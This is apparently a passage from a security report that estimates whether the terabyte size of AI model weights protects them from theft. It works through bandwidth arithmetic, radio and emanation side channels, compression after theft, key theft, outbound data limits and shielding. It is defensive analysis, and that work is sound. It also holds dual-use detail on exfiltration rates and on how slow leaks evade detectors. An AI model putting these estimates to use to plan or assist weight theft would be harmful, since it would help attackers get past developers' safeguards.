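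It is less clear how soon operators could build such sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities with strict partitions, one-way data links and restricted physical access, and concludes that companies can build them today with proven technology. Thiergart and colleagues list it as an open question whether accelerators with the necessary protections will be available in time. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because RAND describes small-scope sites that run finished models with fixed software, while Thiergart and colleagues' draft also has to accommodate training and research.

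The sources disagree more sharply about confidential computing, which uses hardware in the processor to isolate data from the rest of the machine. Guo and Tomlinson write that it keeps data encrypted and out of reach even of the data centre's operators. Thiergart and colleagues, however, write that the commercial versions exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and that data must still be unencrypted inside the accelerator while it computes. Guo and Tomlinson's description is reasonable for a hacker in the operating system, but it overstates the protection against someone with a probe beside the chip.

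## Whether bandwidth limits protect terabyte-scale weights

An attacker with a probe beside the chip would still have to get terabytes of weights out of the building. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise that much data or pass it on in conversation. RAND (2024) likewise assumes that the weights' size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent.

Applied to emanations, the argument is that stray signals and bugs carry data too slowly for a thief, who needs nearly the whole file. Someone would catch him, or the model would become obsolete, before he finished.

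### Size divided by rate

The size of the file is the number of parameters times the number of bits that store each one. In 2025 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K2, which it said has a trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 2 terabytes (TB). Developers often round weights to fewer bits to save memory (quantisation). At 4 bits each, the same model takes up 0.5 TB. The leading American developers don't publish the sizes of their best models, so 1 TB is only a convenient round figure.

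The transfer time is

T = size / rate

and 1 TB is 8 trillion bits.

| Rate | 0.5 TB | 1 TB | 2 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 bit/s | 2,500 years | 5,000 years | 10,000 years |
| 1 kbit/s | 127 years | 254 years | 507 years |
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.6 days | 9 days | 19 days |
| 1 Gbit/s | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |

These times assume that the channel runs continuously and without errors. A teleprinter ran at roughly the speed in the top row, and so did the experiment in which researchers sent 40 bits a second out of a metal cage. The weights are far too large to steal at that speed, but their size offers no protection at 1 gigabit a second. Whether bandwidth limits protect them therefore depends on how fast a channel an attacker could get.

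How long the attacker can wait also matters. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) points out that a leak lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer valuable. This argument is more persuasive for commercial value, since newer models quickly overtake old ones, than for dangerous capabilities. A model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

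### What the Moscow typewriters could have sent

The bugged Selectrics show how little data a very successful operation could collect. Assume that all 16 machines worked for eight years, on 250 days a year, with two hours of typing a day at six four-bit words a second, or 24 bit/s. The total is

16 × 8 × 250 × 7,200 seconds × 24 bit/s ≈ 5.5 billion bits,

or about 0.7 gigabytes (GB).

Only the number of machines and the eight-year span come from the historical record. The rest is guesswork. The estimate is probably too high, because most of the machines arrived late. The shipping dates imply about 60 machine-years of use by mid-1984 rather than 128, which reduces the total to about 0.3 GB. Even at the higher estimate, the Soviets would have needed more than 11,000 years to collect 1 TB.

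This material was valuable because each typed page was useful by itself. By contrast, *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) assumes that part of a model is worth far less to a thief than the whole, and a thousandth of the weights would probably be worth nothing.

But the low total is weak evidence that bugs are slow, because the typists' speed limited the rate and the radio was idle between bursts. An implant on a faster source could have sent much more data over the same kind of link.

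### How much a radio link can carry

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data reliably. If the noise is random and evenly spread over the band, the limit is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N is the ratio of signal power to noise power, not in decibels.

*CTX4000* gives a bandwidth of 45 megahertz for NSA's portable radar. If the signal and the noise are equally strong, S/N is 1 and the link carries at most 45 Mbit/s, enough for 1 TB in about two days. If the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal (−20 decibels), the capacity falls to 45 million × log₂(1.01), or about 0.65 Mbit/s, and 1 TB takes 143 days.

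Extra bandwidth adds relatively little capacity if the signal's total power stays the same. The planned replacement had a bandwidth of up to 450 megahertz, according to Schneier on Security. A receiver with ten times the bandwidth also takes in ten times the noise, so S/N falls from 1 to 0.1 and capacity rises only from 45 to about 62 Mbit/s.

A radio link could therefore be fast enough to send weights, but an implant might not be able to supply them. Shannon's formula limits what can pass between the implant and the receiver, but the implant also has to read the data inside the machine, where it moves far faster. Nvidia's H100, a data centre accelerator from 2022, reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes a second, some 600,000 times the capacity of the 45 Mbit/s link. The data travels over thousands of short parallel connections inside the chip's package. An implant would have to tap enough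 of these connections, pick out a tiny fraction of the data and store it until the radio could send it.

A retro-reflector can't do this because it has no memory. Its reflection changes as fast as the voltage on the wire. To follow a single wire carrying 50 Gbit/s, a receiver with 450 MHz of bandwidth would need a signal-to-noise ratio of more than 300 dB, which no real link has. The Ethernet test used a 100 Mbit/s link and didn't demonstrate continuous collection. Even at that rate, collecting 1 TB would take 22 hours.

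A GPU reads the same weights in every run, so an implant with memory could keep a different small part each time. Someone would still have to build the implant into the accelerator's package, almost certainly during manufacture.

### Inferring weights instead of copying them

An attacker who infers weights from a GPU's emissions can't calculate how long he must listen by dividing the file's size by a transfer rate, because he isn't copying the file.

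An attacker can average repeated runs and use one set of traces for many weights. Horvath and colleagues add that a language model multiplies the same weights by every token in the prompt. A longer prompt therefore gives the attacker more chances to observe each weight in a single run.

Their distant test used 2 million traces to attack single weights, so the time needed to record traces for a whole model depends heavily on whether weights can share them. At a hypothetical 10 milliseconds per trace, recording 2 million traces would take 5.6 hours. That would be enough for a model with a trillion weights if one set served for all of them, but recording a separate set for each weight would take more than 600 million years.

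The first estimate ignores everything the weights have in common. The second is impossible because a trillion weights contain 4 trillion bits even at 4 bits each, so the attacker would have to learn about 200 million bits a second. Horvath and colleagues' receiver had a bandwidth of 2 megahertz, so it would have to pick up 100 bits a second for every hertz.

Shannon's formula limits inference as well as copying. In t seconds of listening, the attacker can't learn more than C × t bits about the weights. For this purpose, S is only the part of the received power that varies with the weights, which is much smaller than the GPU's total emission. Horvath and colleagues don't report that ratio, but two hypothetical values for the same 2-megahertz receiver show its importance:

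| Weight-dependent signal compared with noise | Most the attacker can learn | Minimum time for 4 trillion bits |
|---|---|---|
| −20 dB | 29 kbit/s | 4.4 years |
| −40 dB | 290 bit/s | 440 years |

A real attack would take longer than these minimum times because nobody designed the leakage to carry data efficiently. An attacker with a wider-band receiver or several antennas could extract information faster. The model's size still protects its weights against inference from the leakage, but this protection depends on keeping the signal weak. Moving the antenna closer or opening a shielded door could remove much of the protection.

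The attacker must also analyse what he has recorded. Without knowing the neighbouring weights, he might have to test as many as 2^44 candidates for each weight. Comparing each candidate with 4,000 averaged traces, for a trillion weights, would take at least

2^44 × 4,000 × 10^12 ≈ 7 × 10^28 operations.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Training a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens would therefore take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the attacker could train his own model almost 600 times with the same amount of computation.

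With only the 5,106 candidates in the published test, the same calculation would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, which one modern GPU could finish in less than a day. But that test assumed the attacker already knew the other seven weights in a group of eight, which would be true only for the last weight recovered in each group. A better search method could reduce the computation needed, so a defender should rely on that computation less than on noise and distance.

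### How far weights can shrink

Compression could weaken the size argument by shrinking the file. Ordinary compression has to keep the model fast to run, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with further training. To test how much damage such training could repair, Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models, briefly trained them further and measured their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives about 25%.

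| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | Original | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | Original | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5 |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points at 1.15 bits per weight. The repair used a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the model's original training data. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed copy.

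The larger model did much worse. It received only 50 million tokens of repair training, which may explain some of the difference, but the results don't show that bigger models would do better with more of it.

Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress, because the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 had a very low error when compressed to 0.1 bits per weight. They measured error as how far the compressed weights were from the originals, and did not fully evaluate how well the compressed model worked.

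There is reason to doubt that such a copy would work. If weights behaved like independent random numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, the smallest possible mean squared error at R bits each would be

D = σ² × 2^(−2R)

where σ² is their variance. At 0.1 bits, 87% of the variance would remain as error. Real weights have some structure, which a good method can exploit, but probably not enough to remove nearly all of that error. A simpler explanation is that the weights of larger models tend to be smaller numbers, so an error that looks tiny may still be large compared with the weights themselves.

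At 1.15 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model would take up 144 GB. Sending it would take 36 years at 1 kbit/s or 32 hours at 10 Mbit/s. At 0.1 bits per weight, it would take up 12.5 GB, and sending it at those rates would take about three years or three hours, respectively. Compression therefore doesn't make theft practical at a teleprinter's bandwidth, but it could make a channel of a few kilobits a second a concern.

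The attacker also needs somewhere to compress the weights. Brown and colleagues assume that he already controls the server and can read the unencrypted weights, and they acknowledge that the defender might notice the extra computation. An antenna or a retro-reflector can't compress the weights before they leave. A listener could still benefit because a copy doesn't have to be exact, although errors from a noisy recording may be harder to repair than those from careful compression.

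Training a model to resist compression made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. A watermark looked more useful. Brown and colleagues hid a 128-bit label in one layer, recording where and when that copy was in use, and recovered it without errors after further training. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, but a developer could use it to identify which site a model was stolen from, even if the thief left no evidence there. It is unknown whether the watermark would survive in weights inferred from emissions.

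### Targets that are small to begin with

A developer can adapt an open model by training a small set of extra weights and leaving the original ones alone. LoRA, a widely used method, represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A square table with 4,096 rows has 16.8 million weights. With thin tables 16 numbers wide, the update has

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights,

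or 0.8% as many.

Suppose a company's whole update has 100 million weights at 16 bits each, or 200 megabytes. Copying it would take about a year at 50 bit/s, or 19 days at 1 kbit/s. Inferring it from emissions would also require far less computing. The search would take about 7 × 10^24 operations, by the same calculation as before. A thousand GPUs, each doing 500 trillion useful operations a second, could finish that in less than six months.

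A state could afford this, so computing cost offers little protection for a small update. But the attacker would still need readable signals and enough control over the inputs, and he would gain only what the company had added to a public model.

A model's architecture is smaller still. A 2-kilobyte description would take just over five minutes to transmit at 50 bit/s. The methods behind a model may be worth even more, because a rival can use them to improve every later model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. They warn that such insights can leak through "low-bandwidth channels, such as conversations or observable screens".

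A ten-page memo of 30,000 characters would take 80 minutes to transmit at 50 bit/s. A keyboard bug as slow as the one in the Selectrics could do serious damage in a research office, although it would be useless for stealing weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include emanation shielding among the measures for their higher security levels, but the experts they consulted rated human sources as highly feasible for attackers at every level, so befriending a researcher might be easier than bugging a keyboard.

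### A key without the file it opens

At 50 bit/s, a 256-bit encryption key would take about five seconds to transmit, and a password might take less, so limited bandwidth does not protect them. Horvath and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers attacked AES, the standard encryption algorithm, through radio emissions at a distance, but those studies did not involve data centre GPUs.

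If the encrypted file exists only inside the site, a thief with the storage key still has to move terabytes out, because encryption doesn't make the file smaller.

However, copies of the weights leave sites. Thiergart and colleagues would require any transfer above their network limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Someone who intercepted such a drive in transit, as NSA staff did with hardware, and held it for a few hours could copy it and wait for the key. Backups and badly erased drives also give an attacker a chance to copy the weights. Carrying 1 TB out of a building in one hour matches a link of more than 2 Gbit/s.

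The attacker can copy the encrypted drive and steal the key in either order. If he copies the drive first, replacing the key later doesn't protect his copy. If he steals the key first, the developer can re-encrypt the files with a new key before he reaches them. It can do this when it knows or suspects that the key has leaked. Routine key replacement helps even if nobody has noticed the leak, provided that no copies encrypted with the old key remain.

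Keys for network links raise a similar problem, because someone who has tapped a cable can record the encrypted traffic and decrypt it later with a stolen key. Thiergart and colleagues call for two encryptors in a row, from different suppliers, on connections between sites. A recording would then be useless without both keys. Changing keys frequently also limits how much traffic one stolen key can decrypt, as long as the attacker can't use the old key to work out the new one.

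Some secrets are useful without a matching file. A password can let an attacker into a connected network without further close access, but on an isolated network he would still have to reach a terminal. A stolen signing key could make malicious software pass as authorised on accelerators that accept only signed code, but he would still need a way to deliver it.

The best protection is to keep a key from passing through anything an attacker could bug. A typed password is exposed at the keyboard. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators to hold their own keys and decrypt the weights internally, so the key would never appear on a cable. The key could still leak from the chip, so the chip's resistance to emanation attacks matters more.

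### Limits on outgoing data

A developer can also enforce a low transfer rate. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said in 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the secure systems that hold its weights, and that it expected to lower them over time. Its security systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Thiergart and colleagues go further and call for a physical limit at the edge of each Weight Enclave, which should work even if other defences fail.

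The draft doesn't set a limit, but the transfer equation gives one for any model size and transfer time. For 0.5 TB to take ten years, the limit would have to be about 13 kbit/s. If a thief could compress a trillion parameters to 1.15 bits each, it would have to be 3.6 kbit/s, and at 0.1 bits each, about 320 bit/s. A limit of 13 kbit/s allows roughly 260 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a few people but very little for a laboratory that has automated much of its research. Such a limit works only if the model is much larger than the results the laboratory has to send out.

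RAND's design for highly secure inference sites uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. An inward-facing diode blocks all outgoing traffic on that connection. The site also needs an outgoing path to send responses, and a diode on that path doesn't limit how much data leaves.

Slowing a theft also gives the defender more time to discover it. Brown and colleagues model the chance that a thief finishes undetected as

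P = (1 − p)^T

where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days. In their text-only scenario, with the most favourable assumptions for the thief, an uncompressed 1.8-trillion-parameter model takes 6,000 days to steal. If the daily chance of detection is 0.1%, he has about a 0.2% chance of finishing. Compressing the model by a factor of 32 cuts the time to less than 190 days and raises his chance to 83%. That much compression leaves only half a bit per weight, though, and even at slightly more than that, the smaller Qwen model lost about 8 points.

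A passive receiver sends nothing through the developer's network, so its daily chance of detection might be close to zero. In that case, a slow channel delays the attacker but hardly increases the risk of detection.

Monitoring a model's outputs can slow theft further. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that it could increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about a day to more than 200 days. But in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) found that their detector missed some very slow leaks during the test. They conclude that such leaks might be too slow for bulk theft but could still carry small secrets.

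These network controls can't stop an implant with its own radio or a signal in the cooling water, because the data never passes through the equipment that counts or checks outgoing traffic. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's rough estimate of 1.5 Mbit/s for the cooling-water channel, 1 TB could leave in about two months. The controls also wouldn't stop someone from carrying out a stored copy, and memory cards the size of a fingernail already hold 1 TB or more.

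For the radio, shielding has to do the work of the network limit. Suppose that an implant transmits 10 milliwatts equally in all directions, and that a receiver 600 metres away has an antenna with an effective area of 1 square metre and a bandwidth of 45 megahertz. With only thermal noise to contend with, Shannon's formula gives these limits:

| Shielding around the implant | Maximum rate | 1 TB | 256-bit key |
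|---|---|---|---|
| None | 610 Mbit/s | 3.6 hours | Less than a microsecond |
| 40 dB | 52 Mbit/s | 1.8 days | 5 microseconds |
| 100 dB | 80 bit/s | 3,200 years | 3 seconds |

Real links would be slower, and the implant would first have to obtain the weights or the key. A 40-decibel shield would make the distant attack on a GPU's weights impractically slow, but it might not stop an implant that already had the weights or the key. Sending the weights through a 100-decibel shield would take thousands of years, though a key could still get through in the time it takes to open the door.
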